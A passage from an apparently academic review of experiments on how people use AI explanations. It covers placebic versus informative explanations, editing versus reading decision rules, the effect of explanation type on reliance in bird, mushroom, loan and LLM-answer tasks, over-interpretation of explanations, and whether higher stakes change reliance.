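People can also learn from an explanation they only read, if it contains useful information. Two experiments compared informative explanations with placebic ones, which sound like reasons but add no information. Ellen Langer and her colleagues introduced placebic explanations in 1978, when they showed that people will accept an empty excuse for a small inconvenience.

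In both experiments, "actionable" describes the informative kind of explanation, meaning that its text contains information people can use to choose what to do. Participants couldn't edit the explanations or the model.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, had online workers practise chess puzzles with an assistant that recommended moves, then solve test puzzles without it. One group got only the recommended moves. Others also got either placebic explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous", or informative ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" (attacks both at once) for the same puzzle. The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so quick solutions with few mistakes scored highest.

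The average test score was 0.129 after informative explanations, 0.110 after none and 0.102 after placebic ones. For a puzzle solved in the minimum of two moves, these scores correspond to about 30, 41 and 48 seconds. Informative explanations clearly beat placebic ones, but their lead over no explanation could be due to chance. Satisfaction did not differ between the three groups. The researchers discarded 163 of the 371 test attempts as incomplete, too slow or too full of mistakes, but the share was similar in every group, so this probably didn't create the difference in scores.

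In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people chose the age at which hypothetical Americans should claim Social Security, the state pension. Claiming later brings higher monthly payments for fewer years. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the best age to claim. The placebic group might also read, for example, that claiming at 70 would bring the person the most money, while the informative group might read that someone with a long lifespan should claim later to get higher monthly payments.

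In the test, which had no explanations, people missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years if they had earlier seen informative explanations, 2.87 years if they had seen none and 3.05 years if they had seen placebic ones. Informative explanations again clearly beat placebic ones. Compared with no explanation, informative ones clearly raised the bonuses people earned for accuracy, but the reduction of about four months in average error could be due to chance. Placebic explanations were no better than none.

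Yet people were equally satisfied with the assistant whether its explanations were informative or placebic, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Their ratings of how much the explanations had helped were neither clearly different nor clearly equivalent. People who made smaller errors tended to give higher helpfulness ratings (a correlation of −0.32 between error size and rating), so these ratings weren't completely unrelated to learning.

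These results make ratings a poor basis for judging editable explanations. On a scale from −3 to 3, people who edited explanations in CoExplain rated their understanding of the AI's decisions more than a point higher than those who read them. But feeling that they understand more may not help people catch more errors. The experiments also show that reading and acting overlap, because someone who reads why a long life favours claiming late can do nothing at the time and still choose better in the next case.

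### Correcting a model and trusting it

Acting on an AI's output can also change how much people trust it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 online workers review 90 pictures in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around human faces. Some workers redrew incorrect boxes and believed the system learned from their corrections. The others only marked each result as right or wrong.

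People who redrew boxes trusted the system less and thought it was less accurate, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that correcting a mistake takes longer than noting it and makes it more memorable.

The team's later paper, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), included an experiment with 107 people that separated redrawing boxes from believing that the system was learning. People who redrew boxes were more inclined to think that the system had got worse, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. Believing that it was learning made no clear difference.

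Two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, used a system that classified textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that most influenced each classification. Some participants corrected the category, and others also replaced the five words with their own. Neither activity had a clear effect on trust or perceived accuracy. People in every group thought the system had improved, although its accuracy hadn't changed in these experiments either.

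Honeycutt and colleagues think the difference comes from how subjective the task is. A face is either there or not, so redrawing a box means fixing an obvious mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which five words matter most, so changing the list may feel more like teaching the system their own view. By this reasoning, Jonas might trust the model less after correcting wrong entries in Maria's file, but not after rewriting a debatable lending rule.

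The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In the 107-person experiment, trust did not differ significantly between people who redrew boxes and people who didn't. The clear drop in trust comes from the 2020 study, and the newer experiment reuses that study's data for two of its four groups. No experiment varied subjectivity alone. The text system also gave reasons for its output, while the face system didn't, and each round had 15 passages instead of 30 pictures. Honeycutt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control subjectivity directly.

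None of these systems learned from the corrections, and the experiments didn't measure whether people relied on the right answers. If Jonas trusts the model less, he might catch more of its mistakes or reject more of its good advice.

### Time, effort and practice

Chen and colleagues attribute the editors' better understanding to the generation effect, the finding that people remember material better when they produce it than when they read it. In the classic experiment, people either read "winter–snow" or complete "winter–s___". *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* cites a meta-analysis of 86 studies with an average effect of 0.40, and larger effects for simple tasks such as completing words.

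Chen and colleagues compared editors with a separate group of readers, and the generation effect is weaker in comparisons of this kind. According to *Investigating a mental effort explanation of the generation effect using pupillometry*, it is then about half as large as when the same people both generate and read, and it sometimes disappears. One possible reason is that people who do both pay more attention to the items they have to generate. Chen and colleagues' editors outperformed readers by 0.87 to 2.01 standard deviations. Predicting what a model will do isn't the same as recalling words, but an advantage this large suggests that the generation effect doesn't fully explain it.

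Producing something doesn't reliably help people learn longer material either. In *Does text generation improve learning from expository text?*, Schindler and Richter (2025) ran seven experiments with 631 people, who either read textbook passages or put the passages' scrambled sentences in order. Sorting did not improve recall in any of them. Readers recalled more in four experiments, all of which gave both groups the same time limit. In the two experiments without a limit, sorters took more than twice as long and recalled no more than readers once the analysis allowed for time. Multiple-choice results were mixed, with sorters doing better in one experiment and readers in another.

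Many sorters apparently relied on surface clues, such as sentences that began with a number. Writing a lending rule probably requires more thought about the content, so these results may not apply to editing. Still, they show that active learners can do better because they spend more time studying.

Time could also explain the CoExplain results, since editors spent several minutes working on each tree and readers had no such stage. But people who edited by hand predicted the AI no better than CoExplain users, even though they spent twice as long and made more edits. This is evidence against the idea that time or edits alone produce understanding. However, CoExplain users could also compare their tree with the suggested one, which may have made up for the shorter time.

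Interaction can also help without taking longer. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 people to find mistakes in worked solutions to school mathematics problems. With ordinary text, they were right 73.5% of the time and took about 65 seconds per problem. With three interactive displays that let them step through the reasoning, they were right 80.6% to 85.6% of the time and took 58 to 60 seconds.

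Participants had to judge whether the reasoning was correct, which is closer to error recovery than anything Chen and colleagues measured. But the interactive displays also had colour-coded numbers, a summary of the problem and a new layout, and the most successful one drew the reasoning as a diagram. The gain may come from better presentation rather than interaction, and a static version of the same diagram would have tested that.

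An experiment could separate the effect of acting on an explanation from the effects of time and effort by putting participants in groups of three. The three people in each group would start with the same AI's tree and spend the same number of minutes on it.

| Role | Decides on the changes | Enters the changes | Sees the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copier | No | Yes | Yes |
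| Reader | No | No | Yes |

The editor would rewrite the tree, the copier would enter the same changes one by one, and the reader would watch them appear at the same pace. With the trees hidden, all three would then predict the outputs of both the edited model and the original AI, which none of them wrote. Finally, they would make decisions on new cases with advice from the original AI, some of it wrong. The researchers would report error recovery and agreement with correct advice.

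If editors did better only on the edited model, their advantage would come from knowing their own rules. If they also did better on the original AI, they would have learned something about it by choosing the changes. If copiers did as well as editors and both beat readers, entering changes would be enough to produce the benefit. If all three did equally well, the benefit of editing would be due to the time spent. The study would need about 100 people in each role to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between two roles, compared with 14 or 15 per group in the CoExplain study.

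### Explanations that people can't rewrite

Even if editing an explanation clearly worked better than reading it, that would apply only when people can edit the explanation and their edits change the model. Rules meet both conditions if they are short. Chen and colleagues limited their trees to four levels and 16 end points so that participants could handle them, and each task used only four or five attributes.

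Feature attributions are much harder to edit in this sense. Jonas could cross out the 11 points that Maria's missed repayments added to her risk, but that number describes only her, so deleting it doesn't specify how the model should treat the next person who missed two repayments. Someone could also erase the part of a heatmap that covers a picture's background, but the system would still need a way to turn the erasure into a different model. Honeycutt and colleagues describe methods that turn corrected explanations into new training examples, which is a less direct way to change a model than moving a threshold.

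Their own text experiments come closest to an editable feature attribution, since participants could replace the words the system had highlighted. Replacing words did not clearly change how relevant participants found the highlighted words. But the edits had no effect on the system, and the researchers didn't test whether participants understood the system better.

Users can easily edit a language model's written reasons, but the edits may not change how it reaches its next answer. Chen and colleagues warn that such models don't consistently follow the reasoning a user intends. For images and signals, they suggest extracting measurements that people can name, then building rules from them. They tried this with electrocardiograms, using features such as the duration of each part of the heartbeat, and the resulting model was 92% accurate across 21 diagnoses. They used rules from a medical textbook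 in place of a user's edits, so they didn't test whether a cardiologist could improve the model by rewriting its rules.

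## Does the kind of explanation change how people use it?

Few explainers let people edit anything, so a bank that chooses one is mostly deciding what its loan officers will read. Haag's meta-analysis found no clear difference in average benefit between feature attributions, similar cases and counterfactual explanations. But studies of one type may have used different tasks and participants from studies of another. Experiments that randomly assign people to different explainers, with the same task and AI, make a fairer comparison.

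Two explainers can have the same average effect on accuracy even if people use them differently, because accepting correct advice more often can offset recovering from wrong advice less often. Existing experiments are compatible with similar average effects across explainers, though they can't rule out modest differences. They give some evidence that people use different explainers in different ways, and stronger evidence that different explainers lead to different misreadings.

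### Birds and mushrooms

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, asked 274 people to identify the birds in 12 photographs, using a reference picture of each species. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. The AI was right about seven of the 12 birds. One group saw only the suggestion. The others also saw a SHAP heatmap, the two most similar photographs from the AI's training data (without species names), or those two photographs with heatmaps on them.

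| Explanation | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Heatmap | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar photographs | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Both | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

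Accuracy rose by 4 to 7 points in every group, and none of the explanations clearly beat the suggestion alone. With about 68 people per group, chance alone could produce a gap of about four points between two groups' gains, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

The groups differ more in the last two columns. People who saw similar photographs, with or without heatmaps, accepted the AI's corrections more often than people who saw only heatmaps. They also gave up their own right answers more often than people who saw no explanation. Both differences were statistically significant.

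A rough calculation shows why accuracy can be almost the same despite these differences in behaviour. Suppose people are initially right 60% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. Over 12 photographs, they would misidentify 2.8 birds that the AI got right and correctly identify 3 that it got wrong. Without an explanation, they would gain 2.8 × 0.411 = 1.15 correct answers by switching to the AI's answer and lose 3 × 0.112 = 0.34. With similar photographs as the explanation, they would gain 1.37 and lose 0.62. The net gain is about 0.8 of an answer in both cases.

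The figures on switching are less precise than those on accuracy because each participant saw only about three cases of each kind. Casolin and colleagues assigned a score of 50% to anyone who saw none. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and they tested only one heatmap method and one way of choosing examples.

A second part of the experiment suggests why the photographs were persuasive. Participants tried to guess the AI's suggestion for four new birds from the explanation alone. When the AI was wrong and both similar photographs showed the species it had suggested, their guesses were 34 percentage points more accurate than with heatmaps. The photographs helped people see what the AI was suggesting, but not whether it was right. In the main task, four of the AI's five mistakes came with two photographs of similar-looking birds from the wrongly suggested species, so the explanation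 in effect supported the wrong answer.

*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (2024) compared three kinds of explanation in an experiment on mushroom picking: similar photographs, heatmaps made by a method called Grad-CAM, and visual concepts that parts of the network respond to. Similar photographs improved decisions most. However, the effects varied from one mushroom to another, and all three kinds seemed most effective when they revealed a reason to doubt a wrong classification or trust a right one.

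That may account for the difference between the two experiments, since the bird photographs seldom gave a reason for doubt. It also makes any general ranking of explainers seem unreliable, because if the benefit depends on what an explanation reveals about a particular picture, a different set of pictures could change the order.

### Loan decisions

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, came closer to Jonas's job. They had 288 online participants, most with little experience of lending, practise on eight loan applications with feedback and then decide eight more without it. One group had no AI. The other five saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation and its 83% accuracy on test data. Four of these groups also got an explanation:

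- a SHAP feature attribution
- three similar past applications
- three counterfactual explanations, shown as altered versions of the application
- a rule listing conditions that were enough to produce the recommendation

The researchers deliberately included more of the AI's mistakes than its test accuracy would suggest, so it was right about only five of the eight applications. Across the five groups with AI, people agreed with about 69% of its correct recommendations and overrode about 23% of its wrong ones. They decided correctly in 52% of cases, but would have done so in 62.5% if they had accepted every recommendation.

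Cau and Spano predicted that feature attributions would produce the highest accuracy, but found no clear advantage. Counterfactual explanations came slightly closer to significance (p = 0.015, against 0.035 for feature attributions), but neither met the 0.01 threshold they had set to account for testing several hypotheses. The baseline group had no AI, so these differences may be partly due to the AI's recommendation rather than the explanation.

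Counterfactual explanations look better in a later analysis that separated the AI's right and wrong recommendations. On the usual reading of its coefficients, they multiplied the odds of a correct decision by e^0.87, or about 2.4, when the AI was wrong, and hardly changed the odds when it was right (a factor of e^(0.87 − 0.84), or about 1.03). Cau and Spano put more weight on a result they interpret as people following correct advice more often. But the coefficient they cite measures how much the effect differed between right and wrong recommendations, so it is equally consistent with people following wrong advice less often.

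If the result is real, counterfactual explanations helped with error recovery, which is where people most need help. Counterfactuals and similar past applications appeared in almost identical displays, each a table of three applications with the differences highlighted. The similar applications had no measurable effect, so any benefit probably came from the counterfactuals' content rather than their layout. But each participant saw only three wrong recommendations, and this was one of many unplanned analyses. The result is worth testing in another experiment, but it is not yet a reason for a bank to choose counterfactuals.

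Participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand than feature attributions, so a bank that asked its staff which they preferred might well choose feature attributions, the less useful of the two. The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer effect than any explanation. High confidence multiplied the odds that people followed a recommendation by about 3.4. Part of this effect may have arisen because the applications the AI was confident about also looked more clear-cut to people.

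### Arguments from a language model

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested four kinds of written rationale that language models can give for the same answer. The participants, 125 high school graduates, judged whether an AI had correctly answered eight difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were right. The researchers chose problems that most participants couldn't solve, so that they would have to rely on the explanations, and paid them 25 cents for each correct judgement.

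Palod and colleagues measured false trust, the share of answers people judged to be right that were actually wrong. One group saw only a model's answers. The others also saw the reasoning trace (the text the model generated before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments both for and against it.

| Text shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Correct judgements |
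|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increase false trust compared with showing the answer alone. Their figures don't support this, because false trust was highest in the group that saw only the answer. They suggest that these participants knew too little to tell right answers from wrong ones without help, but if so, the explanations helped. The best evidence for their concern is that people who read a one-sided argument accepted 58% of wrong answers, compared with 54% for people who read none. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the difference is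 about four judgements.

With so few judgements, chance could easily produce gaps of up to about 13 points between two groups. The only larger difference was in how often people accepted right answers, which rose from 60% to about 75% with a reasoning trace or a one-sided argument. The experiment's firmest result is therefore a benefit, consistent with the large gain Cohen and colleagues found from written rationales on law school questions.

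People who read reasoning traces and people who read two-sided arguments made the same share of correct judgements, 60.4%, but apparently in different ways. Compared with people who saw no text, trace readers accepted more right answers and as many wrong ones, while readers of two-sided arguments accepted somewhat more right answers and somewhat fewer wrong ones. The bird experiment also found similar accuracy but different use, though here the seven-point gap between the two groups in accepting wrong answers could be chance.

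People's opinions of the texts were again a poor guide to how useful they were. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, although a different model had written it afterwards. They rated the actual reasoning trace helpful in only 56.5%. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. Yet their judgements were right less often when they found the trace helpful (56% against 67%). Most of the answers whose traces they found unhelpful were wrong, so a muddled trace may be a useful warning that a polished summary would remove.

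### What students chose to do next

All these experiments end when a person accepts or rejects an answer. In *iLLuMinaTE*, Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) asked people what they would do because of an explanation. This is the clearest comparison so far of how people would act on different explainers' output, although the results come from a simulation.

The researchers recruited 114 students online and asked them to imagine taking three online courses. Five weeks into each course, an AI predicted from records of clicks, videos watched and quizzes attempted whether the student would pass. The records belonged to six real students. Each participant saw explanations that started from one of three explainers:

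- LIME, which produces a feature attribution.
- CEM, short for Contrastive Explanation Method, which looks for the behaviours that must be present or absent for the prediction to stay the same.
- MC-LIME, which uses LIME's scores to search for the smallest set of changes that would reverse the prediction.

A language model then turned the explainer's output into short feedback with a graph. Participants compared three versions of this feedback with a simpler presentation of the explainer's output, picked their favourite, and chose one of ten actions for the following week. The most popular actions were keeping a regular schedule (200 choices) and attempting more problems (147). To estimate the effect of each choice, the researchers increased the matching behaviour in the student's record and had a second model predict the student's success again.

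Among participants who preferred the language model's feedback, predicted performance rose by 13.5% with LIME, 14.2% with CEM and 20.7% with MC-LIME. These gains were simulated, which makes them much weaker evidence than observed gains. Suppose the model predicts that students who attempt many problems will usually pass. Raising the number of attempts in a student's record would then raise the predicted chance of passing. But keen students may both attempt more problems and pass more often, so a less keen student who followed the advice might gain far less. The simulation also assumes that people do what they choose, but many students who resolve to keep a regular schedule won't.

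MC-LIME may also have had an advantage because it searches for the changes that most easily reverse a model's prediction, and the researchers scored people's choices with a similar model's prediction. Its lead could mean that people learned which behaviours affect such models' predictions, even if those behaviours don't affect learning. The study also had no group that chose an action without seeing an explanation. Someone who saw no explanation might also decide to attempt more problems, and would get the same simulated gain.

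The language model also makes the three explainers harder to compare, because it presented their output in much the same style. It received the explainer's output along with the student's data and a course outline, and its feedback typically covered the student's goal, progress and next steps. One sample included advice to work on problems about modulation and sampling in weeks 6 and 7. None of the three explainers produces such advice, so participants may have been following the language model's suggestions more than the explainer's findings.

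Without this shared writing style, the three explainers might have led to more varied choices. Swamy (2025), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, found that five explainers gave systematically different explanations for the same students and models. The similar gains for LIME and CEM therefore don't show that students would act alike if they saw the original charts.

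The instructions to the language model may even have mattered more than the explainer. Swamy and colleagues had the model follow different theories of what makes a good explanation, and the simulated gain reached 28.2% when it contrasted what had happened with what could have happened. But six student records are too few to establish that either the instructions or the explainer made a difference, and they call for a larger study.

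Participants chose the language model's feedback over the simpler presentation in 89.5% of cases. Random choice would have given 75%, because three of the four options came from the language model.

### Reading more than an explanation shows

The strongest evidence that the kind of explanation matters comes from the wrong conclusions people draw. Jonas's screen shows that Maria's short time in her job added 6 percentage points to her estimated risk. It doesn't follow that another year in the job would remove those points, since the model might treat fourteen months and twenty-six months alike. Maria learned from the counterfactual that she would have got the loan with no missed repayments and €2,000 less card debt. She might conclude that these two factors counted most against her, but her time in the job added more to her risk than her card debt did.

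Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people on such inferences. The participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, saw four explanations of models that predicted the risk of a chronic disease. For each explanation, they judged one statement that it could settle and one that it couldn't, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". For example, a chart of how important each factor was to the model overall can't settle whether a higher value raises or lowers the risk.

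When the explanation contained enough information to judge a statement, people judged it correctly in 85% of cases with a map of how two factors together changed the prediction, 68% with the importance chart, 53% with a counterfactual and 50% with the model itself. They were much worse at recognising when the explanation didn't contain enough information. With counterfactuals, 39% correctly answered that they couldn't infer whether the statement was true. The study's regression coefficients imply about 27% for the model itself, 24% for the map and 20% for the importance chart. Guessing at random among the three answers would give 33%.

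The explanations that people understood best were also the ones they most often over-interpreted. With the importance chart, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than people who recognised that they couldn't draw one, so confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has over-interpreted the chart. However, each explanation had only one statement of each kind, and some statements may have been more tempting than others.

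To study how such mistakes arise, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One of the explanations was a set of response curves, each showing how an applicant's score would change if a single factor changed. The table gives the most common unsupported conclusions.

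| Explanation | What it shows | What people wrongly inferred | People, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | How much each factor raised or lowered this applicant's score | Whether increasing a factor would raise or lower the score | 4 |
| Counterfactual | The smallest changes that would reach a target score | Which factors mattered most to the current score | 7 |
| Response curves | How the score would change if one factor changed | Which factors mattered most to the current score | 9 |
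| Response curves | The same, for this applicant only | That other applicants' scores would change in the same way | 9 |

In each case, people wanted an answer that the explanation didn't contain, so they made an assumption to get one. Their mistakes depended on what the explanation left out. A bank that replaced feature attributions with counterfactuals might correct one misreading among its staff but introduce another.

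Showing all three explanations together did not reliably help. Participants tended to settle on the one they found most intuitive and treat the others as confirmation when they seemed to agree. One person ranked the factors by their response curves, saw a similar ranking in the feature attribution and concluded that the curves had been a valid way to rank them. This could be one reason combining heatmaps with similar photographs gave no extra benefit in the bird experiment, though Casolin and colleagues suspect that people had too much to look at.

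Explanation Navigator is a chat system that tries to correct these mistakes. Suppose Maria looks at a response curve and asks which factor hurt her most. The system identifies what she wants to know and checks whether the curve can answer it against a list of what each kind of explanation can and can't show. It then tells her that the curve shows the effect of changing one factor, not how much each factor contributed, and gives her a feature attribution instead.

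Xuan and colleagues tested the system on 316 people, who saw either feature attributions or response curves. One group had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed. Another could also chat with a limited version of the system, which pointed out when a question couldn't be answered from the explanation but didn't offer a different one. The last group used the full system. All participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants, this time without the chat. Four could be answered from the explanation. For the other six, the correct response was that the explanation didn't give enough information.

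| Explanation | Explanation only | Limits pointed out | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 49.3% correct | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Response curves | 40.1% correct | 49.2% | 72.0% |

For feature attributions, scores on the four questions the explanation could answer rose from 67.6% to 80.4% with the full system. The overall figures imply that scores on the other six rose from about 37% to 73%. Answering "cannot tell" to everything would have lowered scores on the first four, so people had not just learned to do that.

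Pointing out the limits accounted for less than half of the total gain with either explanation. People improved most when the system also gave them the information they had been looking for, which fits the interview finding that they invent answers to fill gaps. But users of the full system spent an average of 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for people who saw only the explanation, and had to ask at least five questions about each of two practice applicants. Some of their advantage may come from that extra practice. The participants also had no decision to make, and someone in Jonas's position could learn which questions a feature attribution leaves unanswered and still approve and refuse the same loans.

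## Do higher stakes change how explanations are used?

No real loans depended on participants' answers in these experiments, whereas Jonas's decision determines whether Maria gets her €12,000, and a doctor's may determine whether a patient lives. People who skim explanations in an experiment might read them closely if more depended on the answer. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues lend this some support, since people followed wrong suggestions less often when offered a 50-cent bonus than when offered one cent. But someone under pressure may lose confidence and defer to the AI.

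Stakes can be a bonus or penalty, a harm described in a story, or a real consequence for someone, and these three kinds don't always occur together. For example, a student can earn 50 cents for diagnosing a made-up fatal disease, and a loan officer on a fixed salary may lose nothing by refusing a real applicant.

Most experiments vary the stakes through participants' pay. Johnson (2026), in *Raising the Stakes*, combined a larger bonus with a more alarming story. Haduong and Smith (2024), in a different paper with the same main title, threatened to cut a bonus for each mistake. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, kept the maximum payment constant but changed which right answers earned it. Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, used real loans but varied participants' pay, not the size of the loans.

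| Experiment | What differed between conditions | Real consequence for someone else | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | None | Highlighted path, for half the participants |
| Johnson | Bonus of £1.50 or £4.50, and a mild or life-threatening disease | None | None |
| Haduong and Smith | Flat pay or a bonus that shrank with each mistake | None | LIME highlights, in a second experiment |
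| Holstein and colleagues | Which right answers earned a bonus | None | None, only the AI's confidence |
| Chan | Fixed bonus or a bonus that depended on repayment | A possible $10,000 loan, in every condition | SHAP, for those who chose to see it |

None of these researchers compared decisions that had a real consequence with decisions that didn't.

### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein and colleagues give a formal reason to expect that higher stakes would help. In their model, which resembles the cost-benefit account behind the maze experiments, a person either accepts an AI's answer or solves the case alone. A right answer is worth *γ*, a wrong one costs *β*, and solving the case takes effort worth *λ*. Accepting is then worth *P*(AI)·*γ* − (1 − *P*(AI))·*β*, where *P*(AI) is the chance that the AI is right. Solving is worth *P*(person)·*γ* − (1 − *P*(person))·*β* − *λ*.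 The person gains by accepting whenever

*P*(AI) ≥ *P*(person) − *λ*/(*γ* + *β*)

Suppose Jonas is right 80% of the time when he works alone. A right decision earns him €2, a wrong one costs him €3, and he values the effort of deciding at 50 cents. Being right rather than wrong is therefore worth €5 to him, so saving the effort makes up for a loss of 0.5/5, or 10 percentage points, in accuracy. It makes sense for him to accept the answers of any AI that is right at least 70% of the time, even if he would be right more often himself. If the stakes were ten times as high and the effort stayed the same, saving it would make up for a loss of only 1 percentage point, and he should accept only an AI that was right at least 79% of the time.

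Holstein and colleagues paid some groups extra for solving cases themselves, but the maximum payment was £1.80 in every group, so the experiment didn't test that prediction. They gave 180 online participants five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or went to another screen to solve the case themselves. One group earned 6p for every right answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to solve the case. A third earned 3p, plus 6p for solving cases where the AI wasn't confident.

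| Measure | No bonus for solving | Bonus on every picture | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

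Direct acceptance fell by 31 to 38 points, but the share of final answers that matched the AI's fell by only 7 to 16 points, depending on how one reads the percentages in the second row. That row shows that many people entered the answer they had just seen instead of solving the picture themselves. Some said they did this for the bonus.

The gains in accuracy are also less certain than the paper suggests. Holstein and colleagues report very small p-values, but the test statistics would make sense only with thousands of people in each group, and there were 60. The weighting of participants probably caused this. In an ordinary comparison, even the rise from 49.9% to 57.3%, an effect size of 0.25, could easily be due to chance. The experiment does show that people respond to what earns them money, though this may have little to do with thinking harder.

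### A mild disease and a fatal one

Johnson did raise the stakes and found the opposite of what the formula predicts. Participants judged from pictures whether Blockies, invented creatures made of eight blocks, had a made-up bone disease. A creature was ill if it showed at least two of the symptoms listed in a tutorial. They diagnosed 40 creatures alone, then the same 40 in a different order with recommendations from an AI that was right about 28 of them. The task is meant to resemble medical diagnosis closely enough to reduce the need for studies with doctors.

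In the low-stakes group, the disease was mild and its treatment carried little risk. Participants expected a £1.50 bonus, which would shrink if their accuracy fell below 75% and disappear at 60%. In the raised-stakes group, the disease was life-threatening, its treatment was invasive, and a warning appeared on the screen. These participants expected £4.50, which would shrink below 90% accuracy and disappear at 75%. Everyone received £4.50 and learned of the deception afterwards.

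Johnson recruited 60 people and analysed data from 52 of them, 24 with low stakes and 28 with raised stakes. With the AI's help, the raised-stakes group spent longer on each diagnosis than the low-stakes group (an effect size of 0.44) but was no more accurate. When the AI was wrong, the raised-stakes group was wrong more often than the low-stakes group (*r* = 0.27, a small to medium effect).

A second measure covers only the cases that a participant had got right alone and the AI got wrong. The median participant kept the right answer in 42% of these cases with low stakes and in 33% with raised stakes. The effect size is again 0.27, but the p-value is 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, while the first result is below it. Each participant saw only 12 wrong recommendations, so for someone who had got six of those cases right alone, the difference is about half an answer. The result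 on time is also uncertain. Johnson reports it as significant, but an effect of 0.44 in groups this small would normally have a p-value of about 0.1.

Taking longer went with better resistance to wrong advice when the stakes were low, but not when they were raised. In the low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer multiplied the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice by 3.09. Raised stakes multiplied that effect by 0.32, which brings it to 0.99 (3.09 × 0.32), or almost no change in the odds. Johnson makes a stronger claim, that raised-stakes participants deferred to wrong advice more and more as they took longer, but the coefficients don't show this.

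Participants with raised stakes seem to have caught fewer of the AI's mistakes, even though their bonus gave them more reason to look for them. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 70%, which would have earned nothing in the raised-stakes group and, if the bonus shrank evenly, about £1 in the low-stakes group. Johnson suggests that the creatures were complicated enough to make people unsure of their own diagnoses, and that under pressure they left the decision to the AI.

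That could also explain why the maze experiment had a different result, since extra effort helps people find mistakes in a maze but may only make them more doubtful about a Blocky. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet varied both the stakes and how easily people can check an answer.

It also isn't clear that the stakes felt different to participants. The median rating of the task's importance was 5 out of 5 in both groups. If the stakes did feel different, the cause could be the story, the warning, the larger bonus or the harder target, because all four changed together.

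The main limitation for this question is that participants saw only the AI's recommendations, without explanations, so the experiment tests how people rely on an AI but not how they use its explanations. Johnson plans to add different types of explanation in later studies.

### Fake reviews under pressure

Haduong and Smith combined pressure with explanations. In their first experiment, 85 online workers read 16 hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or written to deceive. For each review, they answered, saw the verdict of an AI that was wrong about half the time, and answered again. Some workers expected flat pay, while others expected to lose 80 cents of a $2 bonus for each mistake on half the reviews and 10 cents of a $1 bonus for each mistake on the other half.

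Accuracy was roughly at chance, at 48% with flat pay and 49% with the shrinking bonus. At that rate, a worker would make about four mistakes in every eight reviews. Three mistakes were enough to lose the whole $2 bonus, while four would still leave 60 cents of the $1 bonus. The supposedly high-stakes reviews were therefore worth less to a typical worker, though workers who overestimated their skill may not have realised this.

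The paper's subtitle nevertheless states that performance pressure improves AI-assisted decisions. The main evidence is that when workers were wrong and the AI was right, they switched to its answer more often on the 80-cent reviews than workers with flat pay did (p = 0.008). When the AI was wrong, workers under pressure kept their right answers less often on the 10-cent reviews than workers with flat pay did, and about as often on the 80-cent ones. The reported effect sizes are around 0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is close to no difference and hard to reconcile with such small p-values.

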